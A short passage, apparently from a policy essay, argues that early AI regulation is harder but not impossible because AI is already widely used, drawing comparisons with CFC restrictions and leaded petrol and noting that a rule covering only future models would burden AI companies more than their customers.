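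AI is also already in wide use, unlike reactors or recombinant DNA when their first rules appeared. The older cases suggest that this makes early rules harder but not impossible. CFCs were in millions of homes when governments restricted them, while leaded petrol had been on sale for only two years when officials let it continue. An AI rule can also apply only to future models, so people could keep using the ones they already have. AI companies would find such a rule much harder to accept than their customers would, because they have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars expecting to sell models that do not yet exist.
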